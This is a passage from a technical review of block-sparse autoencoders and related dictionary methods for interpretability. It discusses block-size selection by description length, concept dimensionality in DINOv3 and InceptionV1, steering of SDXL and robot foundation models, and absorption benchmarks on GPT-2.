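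Block-sparse methods have not yet been tested comparably. Fel and colleagues, Dalili and Mahdavi, and Engels's team all made every concept equally common in their synthetic data. In Fel and colleagues' data, each concept appears in about 3% of activations, or more than 9,000 training examples. Many concepts in ordinary text are far rarer, and a block for a rare concept has few examples from which to learn the concept's subspace before it starts to represent more common concepts instead.

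## How large should a block be?

For a real network, researchers have to choose a block size without knowing how many dimensions the concepts have. Blocks that are too small split concepts, and blocks that are too large can merge them. Jerpelea and Ananthram found single three-dimensional blocks that had merged up to three separate line segments.

### Why reconstruction error can't decide

If dictionaries differ only in block size, with the number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed, the one with the largest blocks will have the lowest reconstruction error. A larger block can match a smaller one by leaving its extra directions unused, and in practice training uses them to reduce the error. Fel and colleagues saw this in all three BSF designs, and *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports the same for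 a model that controls robots. In the extreme case, a single block with 768 dimensions reconstructs every activation of a 768-dimensional layer perfectly but separates no concepts.

Fixing the number of active coordinates instead favours the smallest size. Twenty active blocks of six directions use 120 coordinates, but an SAE with 120 active latents can choose any 120 directions, including those. Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on GPT-2 with 12,288 directions and 120 active coordinates. They scored how well GPT-2 still predicted the next token when the reconstruction replaced the activation, with 100% for no loss and 0% for replacing the activation with zeros. The score fell from 99.0% with blocks of two to 98.4% with blocks of eight, while a TopK SAE reached 99.5%. (Block size also affects how often a concept's main unit fails to respond to it, which the section on language models covers.)

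### Counting bits

Fel and colleagues therefore used minimum description length, the principle that the best explanation of some data is the one that lets us transmit the data in the fewest bits. A larger block has more coordinates to transmit, so it is better only if it saves more bits than those coordinates add.

The number of bits depends on how accurate the transmission has to be. To set the required accuracy, they took activations from DINOv3, a vision model that learns from unlabelled images, and rounded them more and more coarsely. Simple classifiers reading the rounded activations could still identify and outline objects when the rounding had removed 20% of the variance. Depth estimation kept 95% of its accuracy only up to a loss of about 10% of the variance. The main analysis allows a loss of 20%.

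The total for one activation has four parts. In the table, δ is the squared error allowed in each direction, d is the dimension of the activation and N is the number of activations that share the dictionary.

| Cost | Bits |
|---|---|
| Naming the k active blocks out of G | log₂ of the number of ways to choose k blocks from G |
| Sending their coordinates | ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ) for each coordinate with variance σ² |
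| Sending the residual | ½ log₂(1 + ρ²/δ) for each direction in which the residual has variance ρ² |
| A share of the dictionary | ½ G b(d − b) log₂(N)/N |

Grouping directions into blocks reduces the number of bits needed to specify which ones are active. With 8,192 blocks of three directions and 16 blocks active, there are about 2¹⁶⁴ possible choices, so specifying the active blocks takes about 164 bits, or 3.4 bits per active coordinate. In an SAE with the same 24,576 directions and 48 active latents, each active latent must be specified separately, which takes about 497 bits, or 10.4 per active coordinate.

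The number of bits needed to encode the coordinates within a block grows with block size. A coordinate whose variance is three times δ takes one bit, and one whose variance is 15 times δ takes two. Activating another unit takes many more bits. Going from 16 to 17 active latents out of 8,192 adds 8.9 bits just to identify which latents are active.

Without the third term, a dictionary could look efficient because it reconstructs badly. This term falls as b grows, because larger blocks leave a smaller residual.

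The dictionary accounts for a small share of the bits. A three-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space has 3 × 765 = 2,295 free parameters, since the choice of basis doesn't count. For example, 8,192 such blocks add 2.5 bits per activation when spread over 100 million activations.

The best block size is therefore the point at which another coordinate costs as much as it saves on the residual.

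### The best size for DINOv3

Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries on activations from DINOv3's final layer, 96 for each BSF design. They varied the block size from 1 to 32, the number of blocks from 4,096 to 32,768, and the number of active blocks from 8 to 64. They skipped combinations with more than 160,000 directions or 400 active coordinates.

The Grassmannian BSF gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four directions, and the Vanilla BSF with blocks of one to three. The Group Lasso BSF tolerated the largest blocks but left a larger residual. The best block size tended to fall as the number of blocks grew, presumably because a large dictionary can cover a concept with several small blocks.

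These numbers are approximate because the minima are shallow and the grid is coarse, so Fel and colleagues trust the direction of the effect more than any particular block size. The limit on directions also restricted dictionaries with 32,768 blocks to at most four directions per block, so a larger optimum could not have appeared there.

The formula for the residual may also favour large blocks. The exact formula assigns zero bits to any direction in which the residual is already within the allowed error. The version in the table replaces it with a smooth curve, which made the best size less sensitive to δ. If the residual is exactly at the allowed error in all 768 directions, the exact formula gives zero bits and the smooth one gives 384, more than twice the number needed to identify 16 blocks. The smooth version therefore still gives fewer bits when the residual shrinks further, even though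 the chosen tasks don't need that accuracy.

The Vanilla BSF result weakens the case for blocks, because a best size of one means that single directions did at least as well as blocks in some settings. With b = 1, the Vanilla BSF is essentially a TopK SAE that allows negative codes, while the Grassmannian BSF becomes an SAE with a tied encoder, which is worse at removing interference. Blocks therefore show their clearest advantage over what is probably the weaker baseline.

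### What the comparison held equal

Within each comparison, the number of blocks and the number of active blocks were the same for every block size. With 8,192 blocks and 16 active, the dictionary with b = 1 has 8,192 directions and 16 active coordinates, and the one with b = 3 has 24,576 directions and 48 active coordinates. Identifying the active blocks takes 164 bits in both cases, so the saving from 497 bits to 164 doesn't contribute to the larger blocks' advantage. The larger blocks do better because their extra coordinates take fewer bits to encode than they save on the residual.

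This is good evidence that the extra coordinates are worth having, but it doesn't show that grouping them is better than giving an SAE the same capacity. A fairer test would compare, for example, 8,192 blocks of four, with 16 active, to an SAE with 32,768 latents, with 64 active. Both have 32,768 directions and 64 active coordinates. Naming the active blocks takes 164 bits and naming the active latents takes 664, so the SAE would have to save 500 bits elsewhere to match the blocks' total. That looks difficult, because even halving the residual variance in every direction, starting from the allowed level, would save only about 160 bits under the smooth formula.

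However, the bit count for naming latents treats every combination as equally likely. A better code could use fewer bits, because the fragments of a split concept often depend on each other. If an SAE's latents always came in the same groups of three, naming the groups would take no more bits than naming blocks. The 500-bit gap is therefore an upper limit on what grouping saves, and the true saving depends on how predictable the SAE's combinations are.

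### How many dimensions do blocks use?

A block of 16 directions may use only a few of them. Fel and colleagues measured this with the stable rank, which is the total variance of a block's coordinates divided by the variance in their strongest direction. For a block of b directions, the stable rank is 1 if the block varies along a single line and b if it varies equally in all directions. They also calculated the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the directions' shares of the variance. It gives weak directions more weight than the stable rank does. Utilisation is the effective rank divided by b.

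Dalili and Mahdavi instead use "effective rank" to mean the number of directions needed to reach 90% of the total. The three measures can differ considerably for the same block. Suppose a block of four has variances of 6, 3, 2 and 1 along its principal directions.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 12/6 | 2.0 |
| Effective rank, from entropy | exp(1.20) | 3.3 |
| Directions needed for 90% | 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 of 12 | 3 |

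(One passage in Fel and colleagues' appendix applies the stable rank to the covariance matrix, which would square each variance and lower the result to 1.4.)

In DINOv3, the average stable rank settled between two and four, even for blocks of 16. Fel and colleagues conclude that the model's concepts are roughly three-dimensional on average.

For blocks of 16, the Vanilla and Grassmannian BSFs had a utilisation of 0.60 to 0.66, or an effective rank of about ten. These blocks therefore have a few strong directions and many weaker ones. The weak directions could contain finer detail about the concept or interference from other concepts, and neither measure distinguishes between the two.

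The Group Lasso BSF had a utilisation of only about 0.17 at the same size, or an effective rank of 2.7. Fel and colleagues attribute this to its penalty, which concentrates each block on a few directions. So the number of dimensions a block uses depends on the training method as well as the network.

The average would also be three if half the blocks had one dimension and the other half had five, so it doesn't show that most concepts have three dimensions. Some blocks could contain several unrelated one-dimensional concepts, like the merged segments in Jerpelea and Ananthram's tests.

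The figure also differs between networks. In MolmoAct2, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* found a mean stable rank of about 5.3 for blocks of 16. So a block size of three may be a reasonable starting point for DINOv3, but there is little reason to expect it to suit every model.

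### Shrinking blocks during training

If concepts have different dimensions, their blocks should too. NDM partly achieves this by merging small subspaces that depend on each other. SASA instead starts with large blocks and shrinks them with its nuclear-norm penalty.

Dalili and Mahdavi tested the penalty on synthetic activations that each combined eight of 128 concepts, with one to eight dimensions per concept. SASA had 128 blocks of ten directions and used eight at a time. For each block that captured at least half of its concept's subspace, they took the map from the activation to the block's contribution and counted how many singular values were needed for their squares to reach 90% of the total.

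| Training | Blocks for one-dimensional concepts | Blocks for eight-dimensional concepts | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 7.1 | 8.1 | 98.3% |
| With the penalty | 4.2 | 7.9 | 97.2% |

Without the penalty, the blocks had almost the same rank whether their concept had one dimension or eight. With it, the blocks for one-dimensional concepts shrank much more than the others, and reconstruction got slightly worse. The penalty therefore adapts a block's rank to its concept, but 4.2 is still far from one. Using the rank of a trained block as the dimension of its concept would badly overestimate the dimension of the simplest concepts.

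These ranks aren't directly comparable with those from DINOv3. They describe which directions a block can pass on, regardless of how much the activations vary along them, while Fel and colleagues measured the variation in the codes. A block that can pass on many directions could still have a low rank by their measure if its codes vary mostly along a few.

### Training blocks of different sizes

Another option is to include blocks of several sizes from the start, so that each concept can be represented by a block of the right size. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried this on their synthetic segments and curved shapes, using 128 blocks with one direction, 38 with two and 90 with three. None of their four selection rules matched the concepts to blocks of the right size.

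1. Keeping the blocks with the largest norms favoured three-dimensional blocks. Most segments ended up in them, and recovery of the curved shapes collapsed.
2. Dividing each norm by √b had the opposite effect and favoured one-dimensional blocks.
3. Subtracting an amount proportional to b from each norm, in the spirit of description length, also failed.
4. Replacing the fixed number of active blocks with thresholds and a penalty on the number active didn't help either.

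A small example shows the first two failures. Early in training, a randomly oriented three-dimensional block captures three times as much of an activation's squared length as a one-dimensional block, so its norm is about 1.73 times as large. Dividing by √b corrects this. But once the blocks have learned their concepts, the same correction puts larger blocks at a disadvantage. A contribution of length 1 then scores 1 in a one-dimensional block but only 0.58 in a three-dimensional block.

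Jerpelea and Ananthram calculated that a dictionary with mixed block sizes would have a lower loss than one with equal blocks if every concept were in a suitable block. Training has difficulty reaching that arrangement. A concept becomes attached to a block in the first few passes through the data, and gradient descent doesn't move it to another because the loss would rise for a long time before falling. Engels's team had a similar problem when training failed to return shuffled latents to their proper groups. Jerpelea and Ananthram suggest that a solution may require direct intervention during training, as in Tournament Top-K, but they leave this to future work.

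*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) does not set block sizes in advance. Each latent is a weighted sum of squared projections onto directions from a shared pool. A single limit allows only 0.1% of the weights in the whole dictionary to be nonzero, so some latents can use many directions and others few. Unlike a block dictionary, the model reconstructs the products of all pairs of numbers in the activation instead of the activation itself.

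In layer 18 of a small Qwen 3.5 language model, five dimensions captured most of these latents well, but a minority needed more. When Dooms and colleagues removed the limit, nearly all the latents spread over many dimensions. They conclude that low-dimensional structure doesn't emerge unless training requires it, so even a method that chooses its own sizes depends on how strictly the researcher limits them.

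## What have blocks captured in vision and robot models?

Researchers can't check the blocks of a real network against known subspaces, so they use indirect tests. They look for blocks that vary with something recognisable in the input, such as the angle of a curve, or they change a block's contents and see whether the network's output changes. The first test gives only correlational evidence, because the network may not use what the block contains. The findings on the image models InceptionV1 and DINOv3 are correlational, while the work on an image generator and on robots includes causal tests.

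### Curves in InceptionV1

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studied ten curve-detecting neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at one orientation, and less as the curve rotates away from that orientation, whatever the curve's colour or brightness. To measure this, the researchers drew artificial curves at every orientation and with many radii. Some of these curves raised a neuron's activation 24 standard deviations above its average.

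The ten curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1 left gaps at some orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the network and found latents that closely matched the known neurons, and others that filled several of the gaps. Each latent still covered only a narrow range of orientations, which Bhalla and colleagues call shattering.

Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with blocks of 16 directions on InceptionV1 and repeated the test with artificial curves. One block stayed active at every orientation. As the curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's contribution m(θ) traced a closed loop, which they broke down into harmonics:

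m(θ) = m₀ + Σ (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ), summed over ω = 1, 2, 3, …

Here θ is the orientation, m₀ is the average contribution, and a_ω and b_ω are vectors that span the plane of harmonic ω. The first harmonic completes one cycle per full turn. The second completes two, so it has the same value at orientations 180 degrees apart. The third completes three, so it repeats every 120 degrees.

Any loop can be written as a sum of harmonics, so some of the variance in the higher harmonics could be noise. To test this, Fel and colleagues kept only the first harmonic of the layer's response, replaced the rest with random noise of the same total variance, and passed the result through the same block.

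| Harmonic | Layer's own response | Block's contribution | First harmonic plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.6% | 58.9% | 65.6% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 18.3% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 16.8% | 12.0% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 7.2% | 0.04% |

The noise was spread over hundreds of harmonics, with almost none in the second and third, so it can't have produced them. The block can't have produced them either. It is active at every orientation, so its response is a linear function of its input, and a linear function can't add a harmonic that the input lacks. The higher harmonics therefore come from the network.

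The meaning of these harmonics is less clear. Fel and colleagues describe them as symmetries the model has learned, and use the second harmonic to explain why some families of curve neurons repeat every 180 degrees. But narrow tuning alone would also produce higher harmonics, because a single slow wave can't form a narrow bump. If every neuron has a bell-shaped response with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the first four harmonics carry 43, 30, 16 and 7% of the variance, wherever the bells are centred. These shares are close to those in the layer's own response. The width is plausible, since Cammarata and colleagues found that curves about 45 degrees off a neuron's preferred orientation often leave its activation near zero. The harmonics could therefore be another description of the narrow tuning researchers already knew about.

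The curve block also shows that the stable rank can understate the size of a concept. Three harmonics span six dimensions. If each harmonic splits its variance evenly between its two directions, the strongest direction holds 29.5% of the total, so the stable rank is only 3.4. This is within the range of two to four that Fel and colleagues found for DINOv3. A block of three directions, the size they used in most of their DINOv3 experiments, could hold at most about 68% of the curve block's variance.

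### Concepts in DINOv3

Many blocks in DINOv3's final layer have a clear subject and vary in a way a person can follow. In Fel and colleagues' examples, one block responds to arches, and its contribution moves steadily from one region to another between the bottom and top of an arch, in both viaducts and churches. Another block's contribution changes from the wrist to the fingertips of hands holding objects. Fel and colleagues also generated images to match chosen points in a block that covers cabbage and cauliflower, and the images changed gradually from leaves to florets.

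These are selected examples, so the researchers also compared blocks with single directions across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, they looked for the block that best detected it.

1. In each block, use labelled images to fit the direction that best separates the class from the others.
2. Score an image by the largest value along that direction in any of its 196 patches.
3. Choose the threshold that gives the highest F1, which combines the share of flagged images that belong to the class with the share of the class's images that the detector flags.
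4. Keep the block with the highest F1.

Blocks scored higher than SAE latents at every sparsity level, and the gap grew with block size. Part of this advantage comes from the first step, which can fit a direction to each class within a block of four, whereas an SAE latent has only one direction. The result shows that blocks contain useful directions for recognising classes, but a fairer comparison would fit a combination of four SAE latents in the same way.

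#### Smoother maps

A concept such as a tree or a shadow usually covers neighbouring patches, so a map of a good unit's activity over an image should be fairly smooth. To measure this, Fel and colleagues took the eight most active units for each image, rescaled their maps to the same overall size and added up the differences between neighbouring patches. With 64 units active, the maps were about five times smoother for blocks of four than for single directions.

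This is what we'd expect if SAEs split concepts. Suppose three latents cover the trunk, branches and leaves of a tree. Each latent's map would have edges inside the tree, while the norm of a single block could stay nearly constant across it. But smoothness alone doesn't show that a block holds one concept, since a block equally active on every patch would get a perfect score. Merging unrelated directions could also make a map smoother by filling in gaps. Comparing the blocks with random groups of SAE latents would help separate these effects.

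#### What a classifier can read from the codes

Fel and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressors, on the blocks' codes and on DINOv3's raw activations. The codes worked better than raw activations for classifying images, and almost as well for outlining objects and estimating depth. The codes' performance on all three tasks improved as more blocks were active.

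As expected, sparse codes lose some detail about outlines and depth, because they discard part of each activation. The gain in classification may come partly from the larger number of inputs, since a raw activation has 768 numbers and a code has thousands. These tests show that the blocks preserve most of the information the tasks need. They provide little evidence about whether each concept has its own block, because a probe can combine any number of blocks.

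#### Lighting and shadow

The best-controlled DINOv3 test used rendered scenes. Fel and colleagues placed twelve 3D models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, under an artificial sun and varied the sun's direction and height. They then ranked the blocks by how closely their contributions followed the lighting across the whole set. One block tracked how much sunlight reached the object and another tracked how much shadow it cast, and both were active for every object. The first block's norm rose and fell with the true brightness as the sun circled the object, at every height tested.

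The objects stayed the same while the lighting changed, so we can be confident that the lighting caused the blocks to change. This avoids one of the main problems with natural images, where a block that seems to follow bright light might be responding to beaches or snow. But the researchers picked these two blocks from a large dictionary because they followed the lighting, so some agreement between the blocks and the lighting was inevitable. The test also doesn't show that DINOv3 uses the blocks, because nobody changed them and measured the effect.

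The lighting result is also a weak test of the need for several dimensions, because brightness is a single number and the block's norm was enough to track it. Fel and colleagues argue that an SAE would divide lighting among many latents, one for each region and intensity, but the block was compared with the true lighting in the renders, not with an SAE.

### Steering an image generator

Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) generates images from text by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF on SDXL's activations and found a block for pretzels. They then prompted SDXL for a picture of a pretzel and ran four denoising steps while holding the block at a chosen value. Different values produced pretzels with different twists, braids and knots.

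The choice of values matters because the block's activations lie on a curved surface. The point halfway between the activations for two pretzels could fall in an empty region and produce something that isn't a pretzel, just as the point halfway between two opposite days on the weekday ring is at the centre. For the first test, the researchers used only values that had occurred naturally. For the second, they fitted a Kohonen map, a flexible grid that bends to follow the data and keeps neighbouring grid points close together on the surface.

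They generated one image for each grid point, for hats, men and cups of coffee. Neighbouring images looked similar. Across the grid, the hats varied in brim angle, crown shape and orientation, and the cups varied in milk pattern, cup design and spoon position. The two axes had no separate meanings, so a user could explore the variations but couldn't adjust the brim and crown separately.

These results are causal, because changing the block changed the image. But the evidence is mainly qualitative. The example images don't establish how reliably a given change occurs, or whether an equally large change to some SAE latents would work just as well. All the prompts already named the concept, so the experiments show that the block can control which pretzel SDXL draws, but not whether it makes SDXL draw a pretzel in the first place.

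### Concepts spread over several blocks

Finding the best block for a concept doesn't show how much of the concept lies in other blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most features in DINOv3 and CLIP (a model OpenAI trained to match images with captions) were spread over several blocks, and they had to set many blocks to zero to remove a feature.

This finding is consistent with the class-detection result, because one block that responds reliably to a class is enough to detect it, but removing the class requires removing every block that holds some of the information. The finding counts against the simplest claim for block-sparse autoencoders, that each concept gets one block. It also agrees with the same researchers' synthetic tests, where concepts split across blocks even though a single block could have held each one.

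Other explanations are possible in real networks. A broad concept such as "dog" may consist of several narrower ones, each of which may reasonably have its own block. A concept with as many dimensions as InceptionV1's curves can't fit into a small block, however well training works. Whatever the reason, we can't conclude that a network doesn't use a concept just because removing one block has little effect.

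### Comparing two models with a block crosscoder

Jerpelea and Ananthram also compared DINOv3 with CLIP, using the block crosscoder from their synthetic tests. It reconstructs the activations of both models from one shared code z:

x̂_A = Σ z_g D_g^A and x̂_B = Σ z_g D_g^B.

Here D_g^A and D_g^B hold the directions of block g in models A and B.

In the synthetic tests, this design often merged a concept found only in A with an unrelated one found only in B. Merging them need not increase reconstruction error, because the concepts belong to different activation spaces and each decoder can set its directions to zero for the coordinates it doesn't use. Training may even favour the merger, since sharing a block saves space in the dictionary and the two concepts take up only one of the k active blocks when both are present.

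The fix is to reserve some blocks for each model, which divides the dictionary into three pools. Both models share one pool, and each of the other two has nonzero directions in only one model's decoder. A concept that only model A has can then use a block that contributes nothing to model B. The shared pool can still merge concepts as before.

To test this on DINOv3 and CLIP, Jerpelea and Ananthram compared the crosscoder's blocks with those of separate dictionaries, matching blocks by the correlation between their activity. The crosscoder learned DINOv3's blocks well and used the pool reserved for them. It represented CLIP mostly through the shared pool and covered CLIP's own blocks poorly. Jerpelea and Ananthram leave open whether CLIP's visual features are largely a subset of DINOv3's or are just harder to recover. The poor coverage is a good reason not to assume the first explanation.

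### Blocks in robot models

The strongest causal tests so far come from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images, written instructions and the robot's current state into movements. In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models*, Swann, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained Vanilla BSFs on three such models, MolmoAct2, π0.5 and MolmoBot, using about 50 million activations per layer. The BSFs had 21 active blocks of three directions each, and the comparison SAEs had 63 active latents. Both therefore used 63 active coordinates, which is fairer than matching only the number of active units.

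Some blocks combined words and images. One block in π0.5 responded to containers in the views from two cameras and to words for containers in the instruction. Different regions of the block corresponded to different kinds of container. Three SAE latents covered much of the range of those words. Another π0.5 block varied with the position of the robot's hand, although the model receives only the joint angles. In MolmoBot, which was trained on simulated data, a block varied with which side of the robot the camera was on.

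These findings are correlational, and some have more than one interpretation. A gripper block in MolmoAct2 formed an X shape, with the two sides of the gripper in different parts of the X. A separate SAE latent covered each side. Swann and colleagues interpret this as one concept that the SAE split. But if the two sides rarely appear in the same patch, the block could equally have merged two concepts. As with the two rings that never appear together, we can't tell from good reconstruction which interpretation is right.

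#### Choosing what to change

For the causal tests, Swann and colleagues tried to make MolmoAct2 reach for a different object from the one it had been told to pick up. They first used activation patching to find three places where the choice could be changed:

- In an early layer, the token for the noun determines which object the robot looks for.
- In a middle layer, the image tokens determine where it sees each object.
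- In a late layer, the token from which the model reads its action determines where the arm goes.

At each place, they looked for a small set of blocks or latents that could replace the full patch. They added units one at a time until the set produced at least 75% of the patch's effect, then removed any unit the set could do without. They measured the effect by the predicted endpoint of the arm's movement:

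R = 100 × (Δ_steer · Δ_patch) / ‖Δ_patch‖²,

where Δ_steer and Δ_patch are the shifts caused by the chosen units and by the full patch. If the patch moves the endpoint 10 cm to the left, and the units move it 8 cm to the left and 6 cm up, R is 80%, because only movement in the patch's direction counts.

The search succeeded in all 52 scenes for nearly every configuration. The researchers then tested the chosen units in new situations, such as a mirrored arrangement of the objects. At the noun, BSFs needed fewer units than SAEs and did slightly better. At the image tokens, BSFs needed roughly 16 to 20 blocks while SAEs needed 36 latents, but the SAE's changes transferred better. At the action token, one block recovered 99.7% of the effect, and one SAE latent did about as well.

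The tie at the action token makes sense because the edit there adds one fixed vector, which a single direction can supply. Counting units also favors the blocks, since 16 to 20 blocks contain 48 to 60 directions, more than the 36 in the SAE's set. At the image tokens, blocks gave researchers fewer units to select and interpret, but they didn't make the change itself smaller.

Training BSFs to reduce the reconstruction errors that most affect the robot's actions, instead of weighting all errors equally, did not clearly improve the results. These BSFs failed in two of the 52 scenes at the noun, the only failures in the study's search.

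#### Redirecting a real robot

A predicted movement can be right at first and still go wrong as the robot moves and its view changes, so Swann and colleagues also let the robot complete the task while they replaced the chosen units' contribution at the noun. They told the robot to put one object in a basket, and the replacement was meant to make it use another. They tested three pairs of objects, with ten trials in each direction and new positions for every trial.

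| Named object → intended new object | SAE latents used | Blocks used | Completed with SAE | Completed with BSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple → banana | 2 | 2 | 7/10 | 9/10 |
| Banana → apple | 2 | 3 | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| Cable → bowl | 3 | 2 | 8/10 | 10/10 |
| Bowl → cable | 2 | 2 | 9/10 | 10/10 |
| Towel → mouse | 4 | 4 | 4/10 | 8/10 |
| Mouse → towel | 2 | 1 | 9/10 | 10/10 |

Overall, the robot put the intended object in the basket in 93.3% of trials with the BSF and 75.0% with the SAE. It went for the intended object in every BSF trial and in 88.3% of SAE trials. The BSF did better in all six directions, so the difference is probably not luck, although the towel-to-mouse direction accounts for four of its 11 additional successes.

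This is good evidence that blocks contain information the robot uses to choose an object, but weaker evidence that the BSF did better because it groups directions. The BSF interventions used 2.3 blocks on average, or about seven directions, while the SAE interventions used 2.5 latents. The search also stopped as soon as a set passed 75%, and a larger unit can overshoot that threshold by more. A test with about seven SAE latents, or with both sets adjusted to the same measured effect, would show how much of the BSF's advantage remains.

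#### Removing recovery from failed grasps

The last experiment used a block to choose training data. In layer 9 of π0.5, Swann and colleagues found a block that became active when the robot recovered from a failed grasp. In a small set of labelled recordings, it was active at 56 of 81 moments of recovery and at none of 25 moments of successful grasping. They then scanned the training data for similar activity and found it in 4,866 of 74,604 recordings.

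To test whether these moments taught the robot to recover, they retrained π0.5 with the actions around those moments excluded from the training loss, which removed 1.38% of the action tokens. For comparison, they selected about the same amount of data at random and with three other methods. One used the average difference between activations during recovery and at other times, another used similarity to labelled examples, and the third used an estimate of each training example's influence on recovery.

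They tested the resulting policies by closing the gripper by hand before a grasp and timing how long the robot took to reopen it. A long delay means the robot has become worse at recovering. They also measured success on an ordinary task without an induced failure.

| How the researchers chose the data to leave out | Average time to reopen | Success on the ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing left out | 3.13 s | 90% |
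| Random | 4.34 s | 100% |
| Average difference | 5.01 s | 65% |
| Similarity to examples | 3.45 s | 100% |
| Estimated influence | 5.74 s | 100% |
| BSF block | 12.93 s | 100% |

These times come from 15 trials per method. The paper's text instead describes five trials, with an increase from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds. That is a more than sevenfold increase, compared with about fourfold in the table, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Either way, the block had a much larger effect than any other method, and it didn't harm the ordinary task.

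Leaving out the data caused the change in behaviour, so the block did find examples that teach recovery. But nobody edited the block while the robot was running, so its role in the robot's decisions is unknown. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of using a block. Two of the other methods averaged activations over all tokens, which could hide a signal that the block detects in individual tokens. Swann and colleagues stress that it is important to avoid such averaging. They also report that several SAE latents cover different parts of the recovery block, but the table doesn't include results for data chosen with those latents.

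## What have blocks captured in language models?

Weekdays and months are a natural first test for blocks because they are the best-known multidimensional concepts in language models. Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann ran this test in the summer of 2024 and reported the results in *Negative Results on Group SAEs*. They trained the same kind of group SAEs as in their synthetic experiments, with latents grouped in pairs, on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2.

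The pairs held related latents, and in many pairs both latents were active on largely the same tokens. At the same sparsity, the group SAE also explained slightly more variance than an ordinary ReLU SAE and disturbed GPT-2's predictions slightly less, although versions with other selection rules did not have this advantage. But the planes the team plotted had little interesting structure, and the team thought clustering an ordinary SAE's latents might well have found the same examples.

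For the months, they collected sentences ending in a month name and picked the 25 latents that responded most. The months formed a ring in both SAEs' reconstructions. Most of the latents in the ordinary SAE responded to a single month, while many in the group SAE responded to several neighbouring months, as we'd expect if they were learning the plane. About half of the group SAE's 25 latents were paired with each other.

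Still, both the ring and the weekdays took many pairs. This is partly because the codes are nonnegative, so even an ideal solution needs at least four latents, or two pairs, to cover a plane.

The team gave up after three months. One of their doubts was how to measure success, since a pair of related latents could represent one two-dimensional concept or two correlated one-dimensional ones. Later tests of SASA avoid this ambiguity by measuring the problems that splitting is supposed to cause.

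### SASA on GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi also used layer 7 of GPT-2. Their main SASA dictionary had 4,096 blocks of six directions, with 20 blocks active on each token. They compared it with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, each with 24,576 latents and about 120 active, which matched SASA's number of directions and active coordinates. BatchTopK ranks latents across a whole batch, as SASA's Mistral version does with blocks. A Matryoshka SAE has small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. They trained each method on 300 million tokens of web text, with three random starts.

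The match isn't complete. SASA received normalized activations and started with a gradually rising learning rate, while the SAEs had neither.

SASA reconstructs less accurately than BatchTopK. Its CE score, the measure of next-token prediction described in the section on block size, was 98.7%, compared with 99.7% for BatchTopK. SASA therefore degraded GPT-2's predictions roughly four times as much, although both effects were small.

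#### Absorption

In return, SASA reduces absorption. Suppose one latent is active on words that start with S and another on the word "snake". The snake latent's direction can include the information that the word starts with S, and the S latent can then stay off. Anyone who uses the S latent to detect words that start with S will miss "snake".

Dalili and Mahdavi measured this with an existing benchmark.

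1. Train a linear classifier on GPT-2's activations to find a direction for each first letter.
2. Select up to ten latents that together detect the letter, adding another only if it clearly helps. These are the letter's main latents.
3. For each word that starts with the letter, calculate how much of the activation's component along the letter direction comes from the main latents.
4. If they fall short and up to three other latents supply at least 40% of that component, count the others' share as absorbed.

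Mean absorption, the average of this share, was 11.3% for SASA and 21.7% for TopK, the best of the SAEs. Full absorption is stricter and counts only words on which every main latent is off while a single other latent supplies at least 40%. Its rate was 8.7% for SASA and 21.4% for the best SAE.

This is the setting where SASA does best on mean absorption. Dalili and Mahdavi tried three dictionary sizes, each with 60, 120 or 240 active coordinates, and SASA had the lowest mean first-letter absorption in only four of the nine combinations. With 60 active coordinates, an SAE had the lowest mean at every dictionary size. SASA's advantage in full absorption is more consistent, with the lowest rate in eight of the nine combinations.

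The extended benchmark covers ten families of words, including weekdays, months, countries, colours and animals. It tests whether the units that detect a family, such as weekdays, also respond to each member. SASA's mean family absorption was 23.9%, compared with 46.4% for the best SAE, and SASA had the lowest absorption in all nine combinations. The margin ranged from half a percentage point, with the largest dictionary and 240 active coordinates, to 38 points.

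#### Scoring a block against a latent

Unlike the other benchmark, the first-letter test scores each of SASA's coordinates separately, as if it were a latent. The basis inside each block is determined only up to rotation, so rotating it could change the 11.3% result.

The family test scores the contribution of a whole block, so the score doesn't depend on the basis, but the test compares a unit of six directions with a unit of one. The larger unit has an advantage even if it doesn't describe the concept better. For example, a single block with 768 directions would have no absorption, because there would be no other unit to absorb anything.

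Dalili and Mahdavi's tests with different block sizes show how much this could matter. The table gives results for a smaller dictionary of 12,288 directions with 120 active coordinates. The last column shows how accurately a classifier identified the member of a family from at most 24 coordinates, whatever the block size.

| Unit | First-letter absorption | Family absorption | Member identified |
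|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE latent | 13.8% | 49.7% | 84.4% |
| Block of two | 12.3% | 51.4% | 92.4% |
| Block of four | 14.7% | 36.0% | 95.7% |
| Block of six | 15.1% | 25.5% | 95.7% |
| Block of eight | 13.2% | 5.1% | 91.4% |

Family absorption falls steadily as blocks grow, and blocks of two do no better than single latents. In the main setup, reducing the block size from six to two also raised family absorption from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the best SAE, and first-letter absorption from 11.3% to 13.9%. We'd expect this if the families need several dimensions, but also if larger units simply score better. Scoring random or clustered groups of six SAE latents the same way would help distinguish the two explanations.

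The trend isn't universal. With 240 active coordinates, blocks of eight had more family absorption than blocks of six, at 50.5% against 36.6%.

#### Identifying the member

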